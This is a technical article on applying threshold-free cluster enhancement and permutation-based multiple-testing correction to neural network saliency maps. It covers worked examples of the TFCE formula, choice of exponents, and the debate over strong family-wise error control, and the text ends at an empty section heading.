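# Threshold-free cluster enhancement for testing which regions of a neural network's saliency map are significant

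## Saliency maps, many tests at once, and the errors to control

Threshold-free cluster enhancement (TFCE) is a statistical method from brain imaging that Stephen Smith and Thomas Nichols published in 2009. A brain-imaging study usually produces a large grid of numbers, one for each small block of tissue (a voxel), and researchers must decide which numbers reflect real activity and which are noise. TFCE raises a location's score when its neighbours also show signal. The researchers then run a permutation test, which randomly rearranges the data many times, to find the scores that are too high to attribute to chance.

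Research on neural networks has a similar problem. Several methods can compute a saliency map for a picture that a network classifies. The map is a grid of numbers that estimate how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer. These maps are noisy, they differ from picture to picture, and each holds tens of thousands of numbers. TFCE is an obvious candidate for finding the significant regions in them, though their noise has different causes from the noise in brain maps.

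### From one picture to one map

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and outputs one score for each class, such as "dog" or "cat". The scores do not show which parts of the picture produced them. An attribution map is an array that gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the network's output. Saliency maps and relevance maps are both attribution maps. Such maps are now common well outside computer science. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) reviewed roughly 409 brain-imaging studies from 2017 to 2025 that applied explanation methods to deep networks.

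The simplest kind of saliency map uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a model whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. Close to any one picture, a deep network behaves approximately like such a model, with weights equal to the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The paper's saliency map is the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel. A colour picture has three derivatives per pixel, and the map uses the largest absolute value. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map.

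A derivative measures sensitivity, or how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score. If a unit's response has already levelled off, its derivative is zero, so the pixels that produced that response receive no attribution. Rahman and colleagues describe this failure as saturation.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. Suppose the score is 2*a* − 3*b*, with pixel values *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. The derivatives are 2 and −3, so the products are 6 and −3, which add up to the score of 3. The signs of the products show that *a* raised the score and *b* lowered it. But large pixel values can dominate the map whether or not they matter much, and saturation remains a problem.

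Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the whole score as the "relevance" of the output unit and divides it among the units of the layer below. The basic version divides it in proportion to what each unit contributed. LRP repeats this down to the pixels, keeping the total the same at every layer. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it. In the two-pixel example, LRP also gives 6 and −3.

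Grad-CAM builds a heatmap from the activations of a convolutional layer. Such a layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a spatial grid of activations, called a feature map and indexed by channel. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the last convolutional layer has 512 channels, each a 14 by 14 grid. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every activation in the layer and averages the derivatives over each grid to get one weight per channel. It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative totals to zero. This gives a coarse 14 by 14 heatmap, which users normally enlarge to the size of the picture.

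The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents Grad-CAM as a remedy for the noisiness of raw saliency maps. Grad-CAM maps do look smoother, but on a 224 by 224 image, 196 values are interpolated to cover 50,176 pixels, about 256 pixels per value. Neighbouring pixels have similar values largely because of this interpolation, which is a problem for any method that treats similarity between neighbours as evidence.

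### Fifty thousand tests

A saliency map describes one picture, but a claim like "this network relies on the lower left corner of chest X-rays" is about many pictures, so the evidence has to come from many maps. The usual approach needs inputs that line up, so that a given position means roughly the same thing in each. It computes a map for each of *N* such inputs, then tests at every site whether the average attribution is above zero. A site is a location where a test is made, such as a pixel, a voxel, or a position or unit inside a network.

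The standard statistic is the t-value, the average divided by its standard error:

*t* = mean ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √*N*)

With 25 inputs, a mean attribution of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, *t* is 2.0. The p-value is the probability of a t-value at least that large if the true mean were zero, here about 0.03. By the usual convention anything under 0.05 is significant. Doing this at each site gives a statistic map, an array with one t-value per site. (Zero is a sensible comparison only for signed attributions. The absolute values in a gradient saliency map are never negative, so their average is above zero practically everywhere.)

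Testing each pixel separately at the 5% level can produce many false positives. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so even if the network had no consistent attribution anywhere, about 2,509 of them would still be expected to pass. Winkler, Taylor and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power*. Neighbouring pixels in a smooth map rise and fall together, so the false positives can form blobs that a viewer could mistake for real regions. Brain imaging has the same problem at a similar scale. *Controlling the familywise error rate in functional neuroimaging* (2003) puts the number of correlated tests in an analysis at 100,000.

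### Two ways of counting errors

The stricter standard is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. Twenty independent tests at the 0.05 level, with no real effects, produce at least one false positive 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction brings the rate back to 5% by dividing the level by the number of tests. For our image, this requires a p-value of about one in a million at each pixel. That threshold is safe but stricter than necessary, because neighbouring pixels in a smooth image largely repeat one another, so the number of separate chances for error is well below 50,176. Chen, Formisano and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling*, call Bonferroni "typically quite conservative for smooth images".

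Control of this rate can be weak, meaning it is guaranteed only when no site has an effect, or strong, meaning it is guaranteed whichever sites have effects. A researcher needs strong control to claim that a particular site has an effect. Suppose the left half of a statistic map contains real effects and the right half contains none. A procedure with only weak control lets the researcher conclude that there is an effect somewhere in the map, but it doesn't limit the chance of a false positive in the right half, because its guarantee doesn't apply when the left half has real effects.

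Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that many studies do not need to avoid every error. They proposed limiting the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the sites reported, with the share counted as zero when nothing is reported. At an FDR of 5%, a researcher who reports 200 sites accepts that about ten may be false. If no site has an effect, every discovery is false and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate, so controlling the FDR also gives weak control of the family-wise rate. When some effects are real, the FDR is the same as the family-wise rate or lower, so a researcher who controls the FDR instead can often report more sites.

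Their procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with *i* × *q* ÷ *m*, where *q* is the FDR the researcher will accept. It finds the highest rank that passes and reports everything from rank 1 up to there. Here it is on five p-values, with *q* = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
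| 2 | 0.019 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.05 | no | no |

The third p-value is above its own limit but is still significant because the fourth meets its limit. Bonferroni, which uses a limit of 0.01 for every p-value, would report only the first. In Benjamini and Hochberg's reanalysis of a heart-attack trial with 15 comparisons, Bonferroni kept three findings, while their procedure kept those three and a fourth, the reduction in deaths.

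They proved the guarantee for independent tests. It also holds under a form of positive dependence that, according to Winkler and colleagues, brain images typically satisfy. The guarantee covers the set of tests as a whole, not any particular part of it. Winkler and colleagues simulated 2,000 tests, gave a quarter of them a positive effect and the rest no effect, and applied the procedure at 5% to two-sided p-values. The share of false findings averaged 3.7% overall but 99.8% among findings in the negative direction, because there were no negative effects to find. Similarly, controlling the FDR over a whole saliency map gives no assurance about a patch in one corner, where every pixel declared significant could be a false positive. Strong control of the family-wise error rate does extend to every subset, which is a large part of its appeal despite its strictness.

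### Reversing signs to see what chance produces

Bonferroni correction does not account for the similarity between neighbouring sites, and a p-value from the textbook t-distribution assumes normally distributed data. The sign-flipping test avoids both weaknesses. This permutation test randomly reverses the signs of whole maps to estimate what chance would produce. According to *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014), the test requires random errors that are independent from one observation to the next and symmetric around zero. If the errors meet these conditions and the true mean at a site is zero, a value of +2 was as likely to have been −2, so reversing it gives a dataset as probable as the real one.

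Suppose four inputs have attributions of 2, 1, 3 and 2 at a single site. There are sixteen ways to assign signs to the four numbers, and only the original assignment has an average as high as 2. The p-value is therefore 1/16, or 0.0625. With four inputs, this test can never reach 0.05, however strong the effect. With five, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. Twenty inputs have over a million sign patterns, so researchers draw a random few thousand.

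For a whole map, the same idea handles the multiple tests as well, through the maximum-statistic correction:

1. Compute the statistic map from the real attribution maps.
2. Toss a coin for each input and, on tails, multiply its entire map by −1.
3. Recompute the t-value at every site and write down the largest one found anywhere.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times, and include the unflipped data as one of the rounds.
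5. Give each site a corrected p-value: the share of recorded maxima that equal or exceed its real t-value.

If only 5% of the maxima reach 4.6, then sites with a real t-value of 4.6 or more are significant, with a family-wise error rate of 5%. Flipping whole maps makes this efficient because each flipped map keeps the real map's resemblance between neighbouring sites. Smooth data have fewer separate chances for an extreme value, so the maxima are smaller and the threshold is lower.

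The control is strong for individual t-values because a false positive can only occur at a site without an effect, and the largest value over the whole flipped map is never smaller than the largest over those sites alone. Real effects elsewhere can raise the threshold but not lower it. Brain imaging researchers have long used this approach, which *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) traces to work by Holmes and colleagues in 1996. Researchers also use it on data other than images. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* describes the same steps for curves over time, with one curve per participant and the maximum taken across time lags.

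Independence is easy to violate without noticing. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* reports that flipping the signs of results from overlapping rounds of cross-validation, where the same data help train several of the models, produces too many false positives. Near-duplicate pictures or successive frames of one video would presumably cause the same problem for attribution maps.

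### Clusters, and the height at which to cut

The methods so far test each site separately, ignoring whether its neighbors show a similar effect. Forty adjacent pixels with t-values around 2.5 are more suggestive of a real effect than forty scattered ones, but with a threshold of 4.6 neither set is significant. Site-by-site tests are therefore worst at finding effects that are weak but extended.

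Ordinary cluster inference tests groups of sites instead. *Cluster-level inferences* (Nieto-Castanon, 2020) describes the procedure. The analyst first picks a cluster-forming threshold for the statistic map, such as *t* > 3, and neighbouring sites above it form a cluster. The analyst then measures each cluster by its size (the number of sites) or its mass (a sum of the statistics inside it, which also reflects their height) and compares the measurement with what chance produces. Sign-flipping can be used again for this comparison. The analyst applies the same threshold to every flipped map, records the largest cluster in each, and calls a real cluster significant if it beats 95% of those. A significant result applies to the cluster as a whole and does not show that each site within it is significant.

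Everything after the first step depends on the cut. Consider a row of eleven sites with these t-values:

0.3, 2.2, 2.6, 2.4, 2.7, 2.3, 0.5, 0.1, 3.4, 4.2, 0.4

A threshold of 2.0 leaves two clusters, a broad one of five sites and a narrow one of two. At 2.5, the broad cluster splits into two single sites because the site between them, with a value of 2.4, drops out. At 3.0, the broad cluster disappears, while the narrow one is unchanged. Measuring clusters by mass narrows the gap between them, but the result still depends on the threshold. With the squared t-values that Nieto-Castanon uses, the two clusters have nearly equal masses at 2.0, 29.9 and 29.2, but only the narrow one remains at 3.0.

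Theory offers little help in choosing the cut. The older formulas for smooth random noise need a high cut to be accurate, and Nieto-Castanon gives their standard setting as a p-value below 0.001 at each voxel. The standard setting for permutation tests in the same software is 0.01. A study of speech comprehension, *Neural dynamics differentially encode phrases and sentences during spoken language comprehension*, used 0.05. With permutation, any of these is valid if the analyst fixes it beforehand, because the flipped maps go through the same cut as the real one. Two analysts can therefore use different cuts on the same maps, both keep their error rate at 5%, and report different regions. An analyst who tries several cuts and publishes the most attractive result no longer keeps the error rate at 5%.

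TFCE removes the need to choose a cut by adding up cluster size and height over all cuts. Each site's new score then goes through the maximum-statistic correction. The gain in sensitivity depends on spatial contiguity, the assumption that true signal occupies neighbouring sites more than noise does. This is plausible for brain tissue but less clear for an attribution map, as the enlarged Grad-CAM heatmaps show. Because each score also depends on neighbouring sites, TFCE may credit a site with signal that is actually beside it. Can neighbourhood information make tests on regions of an attribution map sensitive enough to detect weak effects while still locating those effects reliably?

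## How threshold-free cluster enhancement computes a score

TFCE applies a threshold to the statistic map at every height instead of just one. A site's TFCE score is the sum of contributions from the clusters that contain it as the threshold rises from zero to the site's own value. These clusters shrink as the threshold rises. The weight given to cluster size relative to threshold height determines how much a site gains from its neighbours.

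### The formula

Smith and Nichols, in *Threshold-Free Cluster Enhancement*, define the score of a site *p* as

TFCE(*p*) = ∫ *e*(*h*)^*E* × *h*^*H* d*h*, with *h* running from *h*₀ to *h*ₚ

- *h* is the height of the cut, in the units of the statistic map, such as t-values.
- *h*ₚ is the site's own value. Cuts above it add nothing, because the site no longer belongs to any cluster.
- *h*₀ is the lowest cut, normally zero.
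- *e*(*h*), the extent, is the number of sites in the cluster that contains *p* when the cut is at *h*.
- *E* and *H* are fixed exponents that set the weight of extent and height. The defaults are *E* = 0.5 and *H* = 2.
- d*h* is the thickness of one thin slice between two successive cuts.

With the defaults, each slice adds the square root of the cluster's size times the square of the height. A cluster of 100 sites adds ten times as much as a single site at the same height. A cluster at height 4 adds four times as much as one of the same size at height 2. Smith and Nichols kept *E* below 1 because clusters at low heights can become very large but give little information about where a signal is.

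Most software approximates the integral with a sum. It raises the threshold in steps of d*h*, often 0.1 for t-values, and adds *e*(*h*)^*E* × *h*^*H* × d*h* at each step.

### Three scores worked by hand

A cluster's size, *e*(*h*), changes only when the threshold *h* passes the height of some site. Between those heights it is constant, and the integral of *h*² is *h*³ ÷ 3, so small examples can be computed by hand.

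If a site has a t-value of 4 and its neighbours are all at zero or below, it forms a one-site cluster at every threshold from 0 up to 4. Its score is therefore 4³ ÷ 3 = 21.3.

In a flat region of 16 sites that all have a t-value of 2.5, each site belongs to a cluster of 16 at every height up to 2.5. The square root of the cluster size is 4, so each site scores 4 × 2.5³ ÷ 3 = 20.8. This is almost the same as the isolated site's score, even though a t-value of 2.5 is a much weaker result than 4.

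If one of those 16 sites rises to a height of 4, it keeps the 20.8 that every site in the region receives. Above 2.5 it is the only site in its cluster, so it gains another (4³ − 2.5³) ÷ 3 = 16.1, for a total of about 37.0. The isolated site has the same t-value but scores 21.3, and the difference comes entirely from the neighbours.

A sum with steps of 0.1 gives 22.14 for the isolated site and 22.10 for the flat region. This approximation slightly overstates both scores and removes most of the small gap between them.

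### Neighbours, negative values and the lowest cut

The analyst has to decide which sites count as neighbours. In a volume, each site has 6 neighbours if only shared faces count, or 26 if edges and corners count too. In a two-dimensional image, each pixel has 4 neighbours if only shared edges count, or 8 if corners count too. Suppose two flat blocks of eight pixels each, all at height 2.5, touch only at a corner. With 8 neighbours per pixel, the blocks form one cluster and each pixel scores 20.8. With 4, they are separate clusters and each pixel scores 14.7.

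The algorithm only needs a list of which sites are neighbours, so the sites don't have to lie on a grid. *The Incremental Cluster Threshold-Free Cluster Enhancement Algorithm for Functional Connectivity Analysis* (Cravo, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) applies the algorithm to brain connectivity data, where each site is a link between two brain regions. Two links can be defined as neighbours if they share a region, or if the regions at their ends lie next to each other in the brain. Choosing a definition means making an assumption about where true signal tends to spread.

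Sites with negative values score zero by default. To score both signs, Smith and Nichols negate the map, run the algorithm again, negate the resulting scores and add them to the positive scores. Adjacent positive and negative regions therefore never raise each other's scores.

The lowest cut, *h*₀, is also a choice. Davenport objects in *TFCE revisited* that *h*₀ acts as a threshold, so the method is not strictly threshold-free. With the default exponents and *h*₀ = 0, the objection has limited force because the factor *h*² gives low cuts little weight. For example, in a faint region of 10,000 pixels, all with a t-value of 0.5, each pixel scores only 4.2. A larger *E* would raise this score considerably.

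### From scores to p-values

A score of 37 means nothing by itself, since no formula gives the distribution of TFCE scores under chance. The sign-flipping test provides one, so the algorithm ends with it:

1. Give every site in the statistic map a running total of zero and set the cut to d*h*.
2. Find the clusters of neighbouring sites at or above the cut. To the total of every site in a cluster, add the cluster's size to the power *E*, times *h*^*H*, times d*h*.
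3. Raise the cut by d*h* and repeat step 2 until no site reaches it. The totals are the TFCE scores.
4. Apply the maximum-statistic correction to the scores, running steps 1 to 3 on the statistic map from each round of sign flips and recording the largest TFCE score instead of the largest t-value.

*eTFCE* (Chen, Weeda and colleagues, 2026) counts the unflipped data as one more round. If 120 of 4,999 maxima reach a site's score, its p-value is therefore 121 ÷ 5,000, or about 0.024. This p-value applies to the score, which includes the neighbours' contributions, not to the site's t-value alone.

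The number of flips limits the precision of the p-value. According to the documentation of *Randomise*, the permutation program in the widely used brain-imaging package FSL, the default 5,000 permutations estimate a true p-value of 0.05 to within about 0.006, and 10,000 estimate it to within about 0.004.

Suppose an analyst enlarges a coarse 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map by turning each value into a block of 16 by 16 identical pixels. Every cluster becomes 256 times as large, so with *E* = 0.5 every score becomes 16 times as high. The scores in the flipped maps also become 16 times as high, so the p-values stay exactly the same and the extra pixels add no evidence. Smooth interpolation should have nearly the same effect.

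### What the scores preserve

Smith and Nichols point out that the TFCE map has local maxima in exactly the same places as the statistic map. Ordinary smoothing does not guarantee this, since it can shift a peak or merge two peaks into one.

The higher of two neighbouring sites always has the higher score. For example, if two neighbours have heights of 3 and 2, they belong to the same cluster at every threshold up to 2 and receive the same amount. Between 2 and 3, only the higher site receives anything. If two peaks stand on one broad region, they receive the same contributions from thresholds below the dip between them and separate contributions from those above it, so they remain distinct.

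This ordering holds between neighbours but not across the whole map. In a flat region of 25 sites at height 2.5, each site scores 26.0, more than the isolated site of height 4. The site with the highest TFCE score can therefore differ from the site with the highest t-value.

Some older statistics are special cases of the formula. A site's score is its own height when *E* = 0 and *H* = 0, and its cluster mass when *E* = 1 and *H* = 0. In the 16-site region with one raised site, the raised site's cluster mass would be 16 × 2.5 + 1.5 = 41.5, which is the sum of the heights in the region (15 × 2.5 + 4). Chen and colleagues place these statistics in a general family, in which one function weighs the extent and another weighs the height. Putting all the height weight on one cut gives ordinary cluster size.

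To find which part of the map made a site significant, Smith and Nichols suggest raising *h*₀ until the site's score is only just significant. The cluster around the site at that value of *h*₀ is the smallest area that accounts for the result. Suppose the raised site scores 37.0 and the significance limit is 30. The score falls to 30 when *h*₀ reaches about 1.7, where the cluster still contains all 16 sites, so the result depends on the region. If the limit were 15, *h*₀ could rise to about 2.7, and the site would be significant by its own height. This procedure describes the result but is not a new test, because the flipped maps were scored from zero.

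### Where the exponents come from

Smith and Nichols concede that their formula "may seem ad hoc". They chose the default exponents mainly by trying values from 0.1 to 3 for each on simulated three-dimensional signals, but they also offer two theoretical motivations.

One starts from the list of cluster sizes that a site has at successive cuts. A standard way to reduce a list of numbers to a single magnitude is a norm, which raises each number to some power, adds the results and takes the corresponding root. If the power is *E*, each term has the weight *h*^*H*, and the final root is left out, the result is the TFCE formula. Leaving out the root does not change which scores are higher. (With *E* below 1 this is not a true norm in the mathematical sense, so the argument is best read as an analogy.)

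The same argument suggests a value for *H* but not for *E*. A one-unit increase in a z-score, the normal-distribution counterpart of a t-value, represents more evidence when the score is already high. Going from 1 to 2 makes the p-value about 7 times smaller, while going from 2 to 3 makes it about 17 times smaller. The negative logarithm of the p-value is a more even scale, because each one-unit increase divides the p-value by the same factor. For a normally distributed statistic, it is roughly *h*² ÷ 2 plus smaller terms, which suggests *H* = 2.

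The other motivation gives values for both exponents. Fisher's method combines independent tests by adding the negative logarithms of their p-values. Smith and Nichols use this idea to guide how they weight the clusters that contain a site at successive cuts, so each slice should add roughly the negative logarithm of its cluster's p-value. Fisher's formula for the significance of the total does not apply, because the clusters are far from independent. The cluster at 2.0 and the one at 2.1, for example, contain mostly the same sites. The permutation test determines significance instead.

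Random-field theory, which describes smooth random noise, provides an approximation to that p-value. In three dimensions the derivation goes as follows:

1. The mean size of a chance cluster at cut *h* is the expected volume above the cut divided by the expected number of clusters.
2. For normally distributed noise, the expected volume above a high cut is roughly proportional to exp(−*h*² ÷ 2) ÷ *h*.
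3. The expected number of clusters is roughly proportional to (*h*² − 1) × exp(−*h*² ÷ 2).
4. The exponential terms cancel, so the mean size is proportional to 1 ÷ (*h*³ − *h*), or approximately 1 ÷ *h*³ at high cuts.
5. Cluster size to the power 2/3 follows an exponential distribution. The negative logarithm of the p-value for a cluster of size *e* is therefore proportional to (*e* ÷ mean size)^(2/3).
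6. Substituting the mean size from step 4 gives (*e* × *h*³)^(2/3), which is *e*^(2/3) × *h*².

This gives *H* = 2 and *E* = 2/3, close to the values of 2 and 0.5 from the simulations. The agreement is encouraging, but the derivation relies on approximations that fail at low values of *h*. The formula in step 3 gives zero clusters at *h* = 1 and a negative number below that, while TFCE starts from *h* = 0. The derivation also assumes that the noise is equally smooth everywhere. It explains why the weights are reasonable, but the p-values still have to come from permutation.

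### The exponent for a flat image

A picture has two dimensions, and the same steps lead to a different exponent. In *D* dimensions, the expected number of clusters at high cuts is proportional to *h*^(*D* − 1) × exp(−*h*² ÷ 2), so the mean cluster size is proportional to 1 ÷ *h*^*D*. The power in step 5 becomes 2/*D*. The contribution of a slice is then

(*e* × *h*^*D*)^(2/*D*) = *e*^(2/*D*) × *h*²

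*H* remains 2 in any number of dimensions, but *E* becomes 2/*D*. That is 2/3 for a volume, 1 for a flat image and 2 for a single row of sites. The three examples from earlier show the effect:

| Site | *E* = 0.5 | *E* = 2/3 | *E* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, height 4 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| In a flat 16-site region, height 2.5 | 20.8 | 33.1 | 83.3 |
| Height 4, standing on that region | 37.0 | 49.2 | 99.5 |

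With *E* = 1, each site in the flat region scores almost four times as much as the isolated site. Changing *E* can also reverse a ranking, as changing the cluster-forming threshold did for the row of eleven t-values with one broad, low cluster and one narrow, high one. With *E* = 0.5, the peak of the narrow cluster scores 30.1 and the peak of the broad one scores 11.9. With *E* = 2, the value the derivation gives for a row, the narrow cluster's peak scores 64.1 and the broad one's scores 104.4.

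With TFCE, an analyst therefore chooses exponents instead of a threshold. This is an advantage because the analyst can fix the exponents in advance for all datasets of a given kind. Smith and Nichols warn that adjusting them to get better-looking results is "statistically dangerous".

Current software partly follows the dimension rule. The Human Connectome Project's *Using Workbench Command* gives defaults of *E* = 1 and *H* = 2 for data on the brain's surface, a two-dimensional sheet. For volumes, the project's software uses *E* = 0.5 and the same *H*. FSL has a separate option for the white-matter skeleton, a thin structure that its documentation describes as mostly two-dimensional. The documentation also advises against changing the optimised exponents.

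Other tools apply the three-dimensional default more widely. FieldTrip's *Using threshold-free cluster enhancement for cluster statistics* uses *E* = 0.5 and *H* = 2 in an example on the time course of a single sensor. These data are one-dimensional, so the derivation would give *E* = 2. RMINC's *mincTFCE* documents an R function with the same exponents and a step of 0.1. *On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks*, which compared a speech-recognition network with brain activity, instead used *E* = 1 and *H* = 2 for maps with one t-value per brain location and time lag.

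For a flat attribution map, *E* = 1 has better support than 0.5, because both the derivation and the dedicated surface software lead to it. An analyst using a general-purpose tool may have to set it by hand. On large pictures, however, *E* = 1 can give broad, faint regions higher scores than small, strong ones. The faint region of 10,000 pixels at a t-value of 0.5, which scored 4.2 per pixel with *E* = 0.5, scores 417 with *E* = 1, about twenty times as much as the isolated site of height 4. If the flipped maps contain similarly broad regions, their maxima will also be high, making it hard for small, strong effects to reach significance.

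### Probabilistic TFCE

Spisák and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic TFCE*, modified the method to output a p-value instead of a score in arbitrary units. At each cut, their version uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability, under chance, that a site is above the cut given the size of the cluster around it. The calculation combines the normal distribution of heights with the random-field distribution of cluster sizes. Chance clusters tend to be large only at low cuts, so a large cluster at a high cut produces a small probability.

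The next step is to combine the probabilities from all the cuts up to the site's height. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid eTFCE–GRF*, set out the formulas. The cuts are equally spaced on the scale of negative log p-values, with a gap of Δ between them. If *S* is the sum of the negative logarithms of the conditional probabilities, the site's enhanced value is

*Q*(*S*) = (√(Δ × (8*S* + Δ)) − Δ) ÷ 2

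This formula corrects for counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose Δ is 1 and a site's own p-value has a negative natural logarithm of 4, so the site reaches the fourth cut. If cluster size carried no information, the four cuts would contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a sum of 10. The formula then gives *Q*(10) = (√81 − 1) ÷ 2 = 4, which is the site's original value. If the cluster sizes made the sum 15, *Q* would be (√121 − 1) ÷ 2 = 5, and the p-value would fall from 0.018 to 0.007.

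The enhanced p-values can go straight into a Bonferroni or FDR correction without any permutations. But the method relies on the random-field assumptions for its p-values, whereas TFCE uses them only to motivate its weights. Yin and colleagues list three assumptions: the map must be smooth over more than three voxels, it must be about equally smooth everywhere, and the cuts must be high. Raw gradient maps are unlikely to meet the first because they vary noisily from pixel to pixel. The published formulas are also for three dimensions, so a picture would need the two-dimensional versions. Permutation is therefore the safer choice for attribution maps.

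### Exact and faster algorithms

Several methods from 2026 remove the approximation in the sum or reduce the computing time. Chen and colleagues calculate the integral exactly. As in the hand-worked examples, they use the fact that cluster size is constant between the heights of successive sites. Their algorithm sorts the sites from highest to lowest and adds them one at a time, merging each new site with any neighbouring clusters. It records the mergers, then uses this record in a second pass to calculate every site's score.

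The exact version was compared with FSL on an auditory experiment with 140 people and six other tasks with 80 people each, using 5,000 sign flips. It took 71.3% of FSL's time on average. The two programs gave different significance results for at most 1.6% of the voxels in any dataset, and most of these voxels were close to the significance threshold. The usual approximation is therefore adequate for most purposes.

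In March 2026, Chen and colleagues also reported a programming error in FSL up to version 6.0.7.19 that leaves the factor d*h* out of the sum. If a program uses the same step for the real and flipped maps, the omission multiplies all scores by the same number and the p-values do not change. The formula in the speech-recognition study also lacks the factor, but this does not affect its p-values because its step is always 0.1. If a program instead divides each map's own maximum by 100 to get the step, the omission makes real effects look weaker than they are. For example, it would multiply the scores by 12.5 in a real map with a maximum of 8, and by 20 in a flipped map with a maximum of 5.

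Cravo and colleagues' algorithm still computes the approximate sum, but it builds each set of clusters from the previous one instead of starting again at every threshold. On connectivity data it ran 3 to 93 times faster than the standard method, with the largest gains for small threshold steps and many brain regions. They expect much less benefit on ordinary voxel grids, where each voxel has few neighbours. They also describe an older, exact algorithm in the CONN brain-imaging toolbox, which was slower than their approximate algorithm.

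Yin and colleagues combined the exact cluster sizes with the p-value formulas of probabilistic TFCE. This hybrid took about one second on a simulated volume of about 92,000 voxels. Their Python version of the exact permutation method took 1,313 seconds for 5,000 flips, while FSL took 71 seconds. The speed advantage that Chen and colleagues measured therefore depends on the implementation as well as the algorithm.

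Speed is rarely the deciding factor for saliency maps. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, one flip took about a third of a second on maps of 168,000 to 258,000 voxels, or less than half an hour for 5,000 flips. A 224 by 224 image has less than a third as many pixels as the smallest of those maps has voxels.

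## What a significant TFCE map guarantees, and how false discoveries can be controlled

A site is significant when at most 5% of the flipped maps contain a TFCE score as high as its own. The natural reading of such a map, that every significant site has an effect with at most a 5% chance of any mistake, requires strong control of the family-wise error rate. Smith and Nichols wrote that their test works "while maintaining strong control over family-wise error", but later work, some of it co-authored by Nichols, supports only weak control. With only weak control, an analyst can't claim an effect at a particular pixel, only somewhere in a larger area around it.

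### The dispute over strong control

For ordinary t-values, the maximum-statistic correction gives strong control because of a property called subset pivotality. This means that the joint distribution of the statistics at any group of sites without effects is the same whether or not other sites have effects. Ordinary t-values have this property because each depends only on the data at its own site. Keller (2018), in *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis*, shows why the proof of strong control needs it. The permutation test sets its limit for a map with no effects, and subset pivotality ensures that sites without effects exceed that limit no more often when other sites have effects.

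TFCE lacks subset pivotality because a site's score depends on its neighbours' heights, so effects elsewhere can change the scores of sites without effects. Keller concludes that TFCE guarantees only weak control. This doesn't show that TFCE has a high error rate, because subset pivotality is sufficient for strong control, but a method without it might still keep its error rate below 5%. Keller grants that simulations supported TFCE but says that the mathematical proof was missing.

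Smith and Nichols did not design those simulations to settle the question. They counted false positives on 1,000 images of pure noise, which measures weak control. They ignored false positives close to true signal, partly because it is hard to say what counts as background after an algorithm has used each voxel's neighbours. A second comparison did count these errors, but it measured the average share of background voxels reported by mistake, not the chance of reporting at least one.

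*Localized Cluster Enhancement* (Davenport, Weeda and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides co-written by Nichols, proves weak control for TFCE and states that the method as normally used cannot localise activity. The updated 2026 version also presents simulations in which TFCE has inflated error rates for both voxels and clusters. This contradicts the CONN toolbox documentation, where Nieto-Castanon lists TFCE among the methods that control family-wise error for individual clusters.

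### How significance leaks to neighbours

Cluster leaking, the spread of significance from sites with an effect to neighbours without one, follows from the formula. Suppose a site without an effect has a t-value of 1.0 by chance. If its neighbours are all at zero or below, it scores 1³ ÷ 3 = 0.33 with the default exponents. If it instead touches a region of 16 sites with real effects and t-values above 1.0, it belongs to a cluster of 17 at every threshold up to 1.0, and it scores √17 × 1³ ÷ 3 = 1.37, although its own data are the same. With *E* = 1, the exponent that theory supports for flat images, the score would be 5.67.

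A score of 1.37 is still far from significant. Leaking produces errors when the site's own value is fairly high or the region beside it is large. Suppose the significance limit is a TFCE score of 30 and *E* is 0.5. The next table gives the t-value at which a site without an effect becomes significant, and the chance that normally distributed noise reaches that value.

| Sites in the adjoining active region | t-value needed | Chance at one site |
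|---|---|---|
| None | 4.48 | 0.0004% |
| 16 | 2.80 | 0.26% |
| 400 | 1.65 | 5% |
| 2,500 | 1.22 | 11% |

These chances apply to each bordering site. A block of 20 by 20 pixels is bordered by 80 pixels, and if each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass in 98% of studies. The true figure would be lower because smooth noise makes neighbouring pixels tend to pass together, but the method does not guarantee that it stays at 5%.

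Strong effects can raise the limit above 30, because they also appear in the flipped maps. If every input has a large positive value throughout a region, reversing an input's sign changes the whole region at once. The region then rises and falls as a block from flip to flip, which produces high TFCE scores and a higher limit. A block of 2,500 sites that moved exactly together would by itself put the limit at about 74. A bordering site would then need a t-value of 1.65 instead of 1.22, and its chance of a false positive would fall from 11% to 5%.

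This protection depends on the size of the effect within each input, not on the t-value. A study with 25 inputs and a mean twice the standard deviation has a t-value of 10, as does a study with 10,000 inputs and a mean one tenth of the standard deviation. If the noise is independent between sites, flipping produces a correlation of 0.8 between the region's sites in the smaller study but only 0.01 in the larger one, which therefore has almost no protection. Studies of neural networks could easily resemble the larger study, since attribution maps for thousands of inputs take little compute to produce and differ greatly from picture to picture.

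### A measured excess in one dimension

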